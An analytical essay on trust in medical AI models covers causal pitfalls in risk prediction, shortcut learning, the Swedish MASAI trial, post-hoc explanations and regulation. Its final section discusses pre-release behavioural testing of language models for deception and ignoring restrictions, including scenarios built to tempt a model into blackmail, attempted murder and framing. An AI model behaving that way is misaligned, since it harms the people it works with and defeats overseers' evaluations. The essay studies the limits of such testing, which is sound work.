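For some decisions, a prediction is enough. Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, borrow an example from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only a forecast, because they already know that umbrellas keep people dry. The second decision also depends on a causal claim, but that claim doesn't have to come from the forecast.

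### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler and more readable method, scored 0.77.

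The researchers still decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, and one of these was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the records was real, even though the doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

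Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, but 25% would die at home, and that 11% of other patients die under their usual treatment. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics is accurate for the patients in the records. But if a hospital used it to choose whom to send home, it would start with the asthmatics, because their predicted risk is lower, and five times as many of them would die. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those asthmatics would also have received intensive care. A corrected model that predicted a higher risk for asthmatics would do worse on such a test.

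People often cite this case in favour of readable models, and it supports them to some extent. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially good care, and relying on the network would then have meant sending them home.

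But readable models made the same mistake. The logistic regression predicted a lower risk for asthmatics, and so did a newer kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the records of 14,199 patients. The newer model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Readers could see the asthma rule, but they recognised it as dangerous because they knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it, and someone without that knowledge might have accepted the rule as a discovery.

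It is also unclear how to correct the model. An expert can delete the asthma term or change it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but if hardly any asthmatics were treated at home, the records can't show how much to raise it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors had a second explanation for asthmatics' low death rate, that they watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. The model's asthma term would look the same whether early treatment or intensive care was the main reason. Yet some asthmatics might be safe at home if the reason is early treatment, while sending them home could kill them if it is intensive care.

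Some philosophers reply that whether the low score is an error depends on how it is used. It is accurate as a forecast of who will die under the usual treatment. But each patient's outcome partly reflects the care they received, so nobody should read any score as the risk without treatment. A hospital might use the scores to find patients likely to do badly despite the usual care. Caruana (2022) largely agrees, writing in slides for a talk that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment.

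This reply is right about the score, but the score was dangerous for the project's purpose, which was to help decide whom to admit. Using it to decide who should get more care also requires causal evidence, because a high death rate among patients who receive the usual care doesn't show whether more care would help them.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Even if a model includes a treatment among its inputs, comparing a patient's predicted risk with and without the treatment may not show the treatment's effect. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The PREDICT model, based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One of its inputs is whether the person takes drugs to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs, it gives a risk of 15%.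 If a doctor changes only the answer about the drugs to "no", the risk falls to 11%.

PREDICT assigns a higher risk to people who take blood pressure drugs. These people have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk, and the model has no input for that history. The higher prediction is therefore not a reason for a patient to stop taking the drugs. PREDICT can still be accurate for people whose treatment stays the same.

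Adding more inputs to a model can make it a worse guide to decisions. An analysis of the records of more than 17 million British adults seemed to show that smokers were less likely than non-smokers to die of Covid-19. One likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, and so hid part of the harm, as controlling for tar would. The researchers had warned against interpreting their results causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

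They recommend that models for treatment decisions estimate two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without it. A randomised trial is the most direct source of such estimates. Without a trial, researchers have to measure the confounders and defend the assumption that they have not missed any important ones.

A prediction can also help to make itself true, which *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

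Suppose the hospital used to give radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second were alive. Radiotherapy made no difference to the first group, but without it only 20 of the second would have survived. When the hospital starts following the model, it withholds radiotherapy from the second group, which was benefiting from it, and 20 more of those patients die. Yet the model's AUC rises, because the groups' survival rates are now 60% and 20% rather than 60% and 40%, which makes survival easier to predict.

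The opposite can happen with a drug that prevents heart attacks. Suppose that before anyone received the drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients had heart attacks, compared with 10 of 100 low-risk patients. Doctors then give it to everyone a model rates as high-risk, which cuts heart attacks in that group from 40 to 20. The two groups' heart attack rates are now closer, so the model's AUC falls.

| | Before doctors follow the model | After |
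|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy: deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| Radiotherapy: AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Heart drug: heart attacks among 200 patients | 50 | 30 |
| Heart drug: AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A hospital that judged the models by their AUC would keep the one that kills patients and might withdraw the one that helps them.

Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of an outcome go on to have it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a well-calibrated model stays that way after doctors start using it only if it changes no patient's treatment, or changes treatment only where that makes no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated. Both models in the table become less well calibrated. The cancer model gave patients with fast tumours a 40%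 chance of surviving and 20% survived, while the heart model gave high-risk patients a 40% chance of a heart attack and 20% had one. A hospital could notice that the cancer patients did worse than predicted and the heart patients did better, but something besides the model might have changed at the same time.

The proofs cover only models with a single yes-or-no input, in hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. The cancer case is hypothetical, but the researchers note that doctors do use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating lung cancer patients with a poor outlook. They say the best test is to give the model to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Such a trial could reveal the extra deaths even if nobody knew how the model worked or why fast-growing tumours respond to radiation.

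### Should machine learning have to look for causes?

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Doctors often notice this sudden loss of kidney function too late. Broadbent and Grote compare the work with a 2016 study that also used the records of US veterans. The earlier investigators asked which factors predicted a second kidney injury, and found, for example, that chemotherapy in hospital did but abdominal surgery did not. DeepMind's team wanted good predictions, so they judged each input by whether it improved accuracy, and used medical knowledge mainly to catch spurious patterns.

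The team later acknowledged that their method finds only associations, but stressed that doctors could act on its predictions, for instance by reviewing a patient's medicines and fluids in the two days before an injury. Broadbent and Grote struggle to reconcile these statements, since nobody can plan a treatment without some idea of what it will do. The umbrella example suggests that the statements could be compatible if the model identifies patients at risk and doctors supply the causal knowledge needed to treat them. But this would not show that the warnings save lives, because treatment might come too late or doctors might ignore the warnings.

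Some researchers would allow machine learning in epidemiology only as part of causal inference. Mattia Prosperi and colleagues argued in 2020 that models meant to guide treatment must specify cause and effect correctly, which often takes knowledge that is not in the data. Pearl has argued that machine learning detects patterns and can't by itself show what would happen if someone intervened. Some epidemiologists would use machine learning for some of the calculations in a study that people have designed around a causal question. Broadbent and Grote call this kind of restriction a "causal constraint" and reject four possible reasons for it.

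The definitional reason is that an association that holds under intervention is causal by definition, so predicting the result of an intervention is causal inference. Broadbent and Grote reply that this doesn't limit how researchers may find such associations. If an opaque model correctly predicted the effects of a new sugar tax, the prediction would count as a causal claim however the model reached it. A definition of causal inference could require particular steps to reach a prediction, but then someone would have to justify those steps.

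The metaphysical reason is that associations arise from an underlying causal reality, so research that ignores this reality is incomplete. Broadbent and Grote answer that philosophers disagree about whether such a reality exists, and that scientists should not base their methods on one side of the dispute.

The epistemological reason is that nobody is warranted in predicting the result of an intervention without first doing causal inference. Broadbent and Grote accept that people should be uneasy about staking public health on predictions they can't explain. But people already rely on things they don't understand, such as anaesthesia, because of their track record, and an unconstrained model might be right. They conclude that researchers should proceed carefully and that gaps in current knowledge are a reason to try new methods.

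The pragmatic reason for requiring every study to look for causes is that this is the only practical way to find interventions that work, even if other ways are possible in principle. Broadbent and Grote reply that researchers can look for causes whenever that seems best, without such a rule.

These replies make a good case against forbidding the research, but a weaker one for acting on its results. The pneumonia models had a good track record of predicting deaths under the usual care, but that was no reason to trust them about sending patients home. If a model instead has a record of recommending changes that then improved people's health, someone has been testing interventions, and a fair comparison of the results would itself be causal inference. Anaesthesia earned its reputation this way. So the epistemological reason seems right about what warrants an intervention, even though it doesn't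 justify banning other ways of looking for one.

Broadbent and Grote also argue in favour of leaving machine learning unconstrained. Anyone drawing a causal diagram has to choose the variables first, and epidemiologists may not yet have the right ones. Obesity, for example, may be several conditions, and it can be both a cause and an effect of avoiding exercise. A model might recommend an odd mixture of food prices, exercise and television programmes that works for reasons nobody can state, just as Go programs have found strong moves that surprised human players. In 2022 they could not give an example of this from public health.

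The comparison with Go is weaker than it looks, as Broadbent and Grote partly admit. Hernán and colleagues explain that a Go program has the complete rules and can play as many games as it needs, so each move it tries is an experiment. The program learns from interventions, whereas a model fitted to health records learns only from what people happened to do. A public health system that experimented on the public, trying thousands of policies and observing the results, would be more like the Go program.

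### From a prediction to a decision

In a later chapter on public health, Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that the 2022 paper sidesteps the question of how to get from a prediction to an intervention. They propose two conditions: the model must stay accurate when circumstances change within reason, and people must be able to learn from it when and how to intervene. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, failed the first condition in 2013, when news coverage led many more people to search for flu and the model greatly overestimated cases.

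They also doubt that causal methods are always a realistic alternative. These methods often assume that researchers have measured every important confounder, which is hard to believe in a field as messy as public health, and trials can be slow, expensive or unethical. This criticism is fair for causal estimates based on weak assumptions, but a poor causal estimate doesn't make a prediction a better guide to action.

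A prediction can sometimes guide an action without measuring the action's effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2019), in *Causal Classification*, found that models which only predicted outcomes did very well at choosing targets for online advertising. An advertiser with a limited budget mainly needs to rank people by how much an advert would influence them. Ranking them by how likely they are to buy works if the likeliest buyers are also the people an advert influences most. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with the best outlook gained nothing from treatment, so the same approach picked the wrong people. Some evidence about effects is needed to tell which situation applies.

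Grote and Buchholz's main example is a 2022 study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer of how emergency doctors test for heart attacks. The researchers trained a model on about 250,000 visits to one hospital to predict test results. They compared its predictions with the doctors' choices and found that doctors tested many low-risk patients but failed to test many high-risk ones. The model lacked some information the doctors had, such as how a patient looked, so the researchers also checked whether untested patients had serious heart trouble in the next 30 days.

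Health officials who want to reduce unnecessary tests often try to discourage testing in general. The researchers found that staff who ordered fewer tests did so for high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones. A general cut would therefore probably leave more heart attacks undiagnosed. Grote and Buchholz think the study gives officials a good reason to avoid that policy, but much less help in choosing a better one. An obvious option is to show doctors the model's predictions, but doctors might not follow them, or might follow them even when they had noticed something the model missed.

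## Is tested performance enough to trust an opaque medical model?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge an opaque AI system by how well it does in careful tests, and should not reject it merely because nobody can explain its outputs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use treatments such as lithium, whose mechanisms are unknown, when good evidence shows that they work.
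2. In medicine, the results of good trials are often more secure than the theories that are supposed to explain them.
3. Doctors who choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will miss more diagnoses or order more needless tests.
4. So, unless the easier system brings some benefit that makes up for this, patients are better off with the more accurate one.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, quote his verdict that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", but they disagree with it.

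The second premise has a good deal of historical support, and London's examples include radical mastectomy and beta-carotene supplements. He doesn't extend the argument to fields like structural engineering, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough that people can reasonably expect them to explain why a bridge will stand. Even in medicine, he doesn't think a good score is enough. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and he wants trials that compare it with ordinary care. The first premise therefore supports trusting an opaque model only if the evidence for the model is about as good as the evidence for the drug.

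Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, agree with much of this. They think accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, just as citrus fruit's success against scurvy justified giving it to sailors before anyone knew why it worked. But they think researchers should keep looking for explanations because these may improve care for future patients. They add that doctors must know exactly what a model's terms mean. A review of models that predict acute kidney injury found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to follow the standard definition, but most of their versions of it left out urine output. A doctor who knows that such a model is 90% accurate, but not which definition it uses, doesn't know exactly what it predicts.

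### Reliability without explanation

London's conclusion fits a theory of knowledge called process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. For example, people who know nothing about the retina can still be justified in believing what they see.

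In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They listed four sources of reliability: checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data, checks that its results don't depend on arbitrary details, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types: technical performance, such as a low error rate; how well the program puts scientific concepts and theories into practice; and acceptance by the wider community after testing and debate, which can include clinical trials.

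On this account, high accuracy is not enough. Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network's AUC was 0.95. When they retrained it with random labels, it was right only 48% of the time, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Critics noticed that many of the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly. No established science connects the shape of a face with crime, and Durán concludes that nobody was justified in believing the network's verdict about anyone.

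Durán thinks that showing how the network reached its outputs would not have justified them. That seems right, but such an explanation could have given people a reason to reject the outputs, for instance by revealing that the network relied on smiles.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one egregious error can disqualify an algorithm from being called reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that this depends on the source of the error. An error that disappears when the algorithm is rerun under similar conditions may have been bad luck, but if it recurs, one of the grounds for trusting the algorithm was probably inadequate, wrong or missing. The American system NarxCare, for example, wrongly flagged a woman as misusing drugs because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and nobody had checked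 for that.

Rerunning a trained network on the same medical image does little to show whether a mistake is systematic, because the network normally gives the same output each time. Nearly every mistake would count as systematic by that test. Checking whether the network also fails on similar patients would be more informative.

Reliabilism also leaves doctors with a practical problem, because a system can be reliable even if they have no way to know that it is. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that people who act on a result need their own reasons for thinking it reliable, and that they usually have to get these from institutions that divide up the work of checking. They also think that assessing reliability requires considering who uses the system and what is ethically at stake. A hospital might reasonably accept an error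 rate for sorting its post that it would reject for reading its scans.

### Validation or explanation?

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views. According to the Validation View, doctors are justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. According to the Explanation View, they are justified only if they receive an explanation of why the system produced that output. The views conflict when a system has passed its tests but comes without explanations.

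Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients are supposed to make together. In a case he borrows from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks she lacks information she needs for an informed choice. He accepts that tested accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

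The patient needs more than a recommendation. She may want to know what is likely to happen to her under each treatment and how sure anyone can be. Trials can help answer that without explaining the disease or the model, and a system that supplied only a ranking would serve her poorly even if everyone could read its code. Or she may want to know why the system ranked the operation first in her case. The answer could matter a great deal if, for example, the ranking was based on a genetic mutation she doesn't have, but it would not explain why the operation works better.

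Holm also argues that no model's output can settle what to do, because the right choice depends partly on what the patient values. A patient may refuse the most effective treatment because it would stop her from doing something she loves. This is true, but it applies equally to a model that everyone understands.

### Is an opaque model like a drug?

The Validation View gets much of its appeal from comparing black-box models with drugs. Carissa Véliz and colleagues, whom Pierce and colleagues quote, object to this comparison because aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas "many black-box algorithms change as they get new information".

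Makers of medical systems usually fix the parameters before sale and change them only when they release a new version. As with a reformulated drug, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial mammography system on past records. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older version to 87.1%. For cancers that had appeared between screenings, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older. Only testing could show that the update improved the first measure and left the second about the same.

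Even a model that never changes can become less accurate, because a hospital may buy new scanners or start to see different patients. Drugs can also become less effective, as when bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic.

A more serious difference between drugs and medical models is how people test them. Drugs normally have to succeed in controlled trials on patients before anyone can sell them, whereas developers test many models only on stored records. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one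 patient at a time, so they could not work out these rates themselves.

This case supports London more than his critics. The hospitals used a model without adequate evidence that it worked, and they could not have learned from explanations of its alerts how many cases produced no alert. But the case is awkward for the Validation View as Holm states it, because drugs and devices are tested very differently, and passing a drug-style trial is a much better reason for trust than passing a check on stored records.

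### Shortcuts

Confounding can also become part of how a model makes predictions, whereas with a drug it can only mislead people about the drug. A model fitted to confounded records may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. A network could also identify with more than 99.9% accuracy which of the two institutions an X-ray came from, perhaps by using clues such as the metal markers staff place in the corner of the image.

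In this test, the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied just over a quarter of the test X-rays but more than nine-tenths of the pneumonia cases. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of about 0.86.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same fault in Covid-19 models in 2021. Developers had often taken X-rays of Covid patients from one collection and those of other people from another, so anything that differed between the collections predicted the diagnosis. In one of their tests, the AUC fell from about 0.99 on X-rays from the original sources to about 0.7 on those from elsewhere. The networks had relied partly on lettering in the images and on how patients were positioned.

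Those networks are old for machine learning, but later work suggests that shortcuts remain easy to learn. In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although nothing in a knee shows what someone eats or drinks. The networks presumably picked up traces of the clinic, the equipment or the patient's background. In the same year Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that developers could correct medical-image models that used clues to race, sex or age, but that the corrections often failed at new hospitals.

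A test on more records from the same source can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Tests at other hospitals can expose it, but only if those hospitals don't share the misleading pattern. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, outside tests showed that the networks failed, and tools that highlight the parts of an image a network relies on helped to show why.

### The Swedish mammography trial

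"Using this model means that screening misses fewer cancers" is a causal claim. The cause is a screening programme's decision to use the model, and the effect is fewer missed cancers among the women screened. Researchers can test the claim by random assignment, as they would test a drug, without knowing how the model works or even whether it uses shortcuts. If shortcuts make it miss too many tumours, more women in the AI group than in the control group will later turn out to have cancer.

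Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

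The investigators first checked safety in about 80,000 women and found no sign that AI support reduced the number of cancers detected. They then reported cancers detected at screening for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers detected at screening.

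| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut radiologists' readings by 44%. Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Chance is also fairly unlikely to explain the difference in sensitivity (P = 0.031), which is the share of cancers that screening caught. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

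The investigators had decided in advance to treat the AI method as no worse for interval cancers if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The investigators presented the lower numbers of large and aggressive cancers only descriptively.

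The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. If those figures are roughly right, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Some would probably have been found then, and finding them earlier may help, but others may never have caused harm.

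The higher sensitivity can't settle this question, because a harmless tumour found at screening counts as a success. If AI had found 1.4 more harmless tumours per 1,000 women and changed nothing else, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more hopeful. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel thinks suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is somewhat reassuring because invasive cancers are the kind that can spread, but a few grow too slowly to cause trouble. Longer follow-up would provide better evidence.

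The trial also tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* identifies the version as 1.7. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported reading, and any that install a later version or a competitor's product are extrapolating from the trial. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't show that AI could safely read any of them alone. Countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would also be starting from a different standard than Sweden.

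### Accurate models and the doctors who use them

MASAI tested radiologists and AI together, which matters because an accurate model doesn't always make its users more accurate. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

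Doctors can also trust a system too much. In another experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would get wrong, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in practice.

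Hatherley and colleagues use this gap between accuracy and results against London. They say that a more accurate system may do less for patients if doctors ignore it or misread it, and that doctors are more likely to reject advice from a system they can't understand. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time when left alone. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only 40% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. A readable system is right 92% of the time and they follow it in 90% of cases:

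- opaque: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%
- readable: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%

The less accurate system gives better results, but only if doctors follow the readable system more often, and they may not. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. People followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one, and were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information. Doctors reading scans might behave differently.

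London also wanted trials against ordinary care, and a trial comparing an opaque system with a readable one would measure the effects of both accuracy and doctors' reactions. The remaining disagreement is about which system a hospital should prefer before such a trial exists.

### Explanations after the fact

Developers can try to satisfy the Explanation View by leaving the opaque model unchanged and adding a second program that explains its outputs. For a scan, this program might produce a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the result. For a patient's records, a method called LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on inputs close to that patient's. In Durán's example, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

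Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that such explanations offer false hope. Holm describes one of their objections, the "interpretability gap". A heat map shows which part of an image was important to the model's answer, but not what in that part made it important. A doctor who sees a bright patch over part of the lung will probably assume that the model used whatever the doctor would have looked for. Boris Babic and colleagues objected that year that the explanations are rationales produced afterwards, and may have nothing to do with why the model gave its answer.

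The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin put the point more strongly in 2019, arguing that a simple explanation could replace the opaque model if it matched the model in every case. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and a doctor can't easily tell which.

Holm replies that scientists also explain things with simplified models. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. But scientists know from experiments when the law is close enough and when it fails, for instance at high pressure. According to Sánchez, small changes in a patient's data can change an after-the-fact explanation, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Holm himself says that such explanations still have to reach the standard of well-tested scientific models.

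In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was over 80, lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps that should have revealed the bias, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Many of the clinicians may not have known how to read the maps, so training might help.

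Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely on thorough testing in many different populations, and that explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults. Rudin concludes instead that hospitals should use models that don't need a separate explanation.

### Models that people can read

Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age, blood pressure and test results, she says, carefully built readable models often do about as well as neural networks. They can become more accurate, because developers can see errors and correct the data. She would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only if nobody could build a readable one just as accurate.

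The pneumonia records support Rudin's claim to some extent. The newer readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to them had an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a more complicated method. If Rudin is right about such data, London's third premise is false for them, since patients lose nothing when doctors choose the readable model. Her claim is harder to defend for images, where the inputs are millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. She and her colleagues have built image models that compare parts of a new picture with examples from the training data, with little loss of accuracy in some tests. But a doctor can see that a model matched two patches of tissue and still not know which similarities led to the match, so some of the interpretability gap remains.

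A readable model can also be unsafe, as the asthma rule showed. London warns that people who can read a model may be tempted to treat its associations as causes and use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on. Still, if a readable and an opaque model do equally well in the same tests, the readable one seems the better choice because its users have another way to find mistakes.

### What regulators required in 2026

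In 2026, American and European regulators generally did not require an explanation of every output or a randomised trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Makers brought most of them to market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, which rarely requires a trial that measures patients' health.

The FDA has sometimes asked for more evidence. One system detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a specialist checking the result. Its makers tested it in ordinary clinics on 900 people with diabetes, and Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met targets set in advance. The test measured the system's accuracy but not whether using it saves patients' sight.

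The FDA also lets a maker submit a plan that describes the updates it expects to make to a model and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. This addresses part of the contrast between models and drugs, though the tests need not include another trial on patients.

Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't use this exemption. For other programs, an explanation can help exempt the maker from having to show the FDA how well the product works, which is nearly the opposite of what London recommends.

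The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both testing and a degree of transparency. AI systems in the riskier kinds of medical device must be suitably accurate and robust, and clear enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Makers must also design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act does not require that doctors receive an explanation of each result, and its separate right to an explanation of certain decisions does not cover most medical devices. These rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

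## How far do behavioural tests support trust in general-purpose AI models?

A medical model usually has one task, so a trial can measure how well it does that task. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no single task. People ask the same model to explain a contract, write software and plan a meal, and increasingly let it act for them by running programs or sending messages. Developers can't run a trial for every use. Before releasing a model, they give it thousands of test prompts and look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what they intend, such as deceiving people or ignoring restrictions. If they find little, they infer that the model will rarely behave badly in use.

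### What a clean record rules out

A model can pass every test and still fail many times in use. If it fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 straight passes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n straight passes give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence. A rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still produce nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million straight passes.

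The tests also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to report results from scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, says that these tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a thousand variants of one scenario get the same response for the same reason, they are worth little more than one test. With only three independent results, all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. (The 3/n shortcut works only for larger numbers.)

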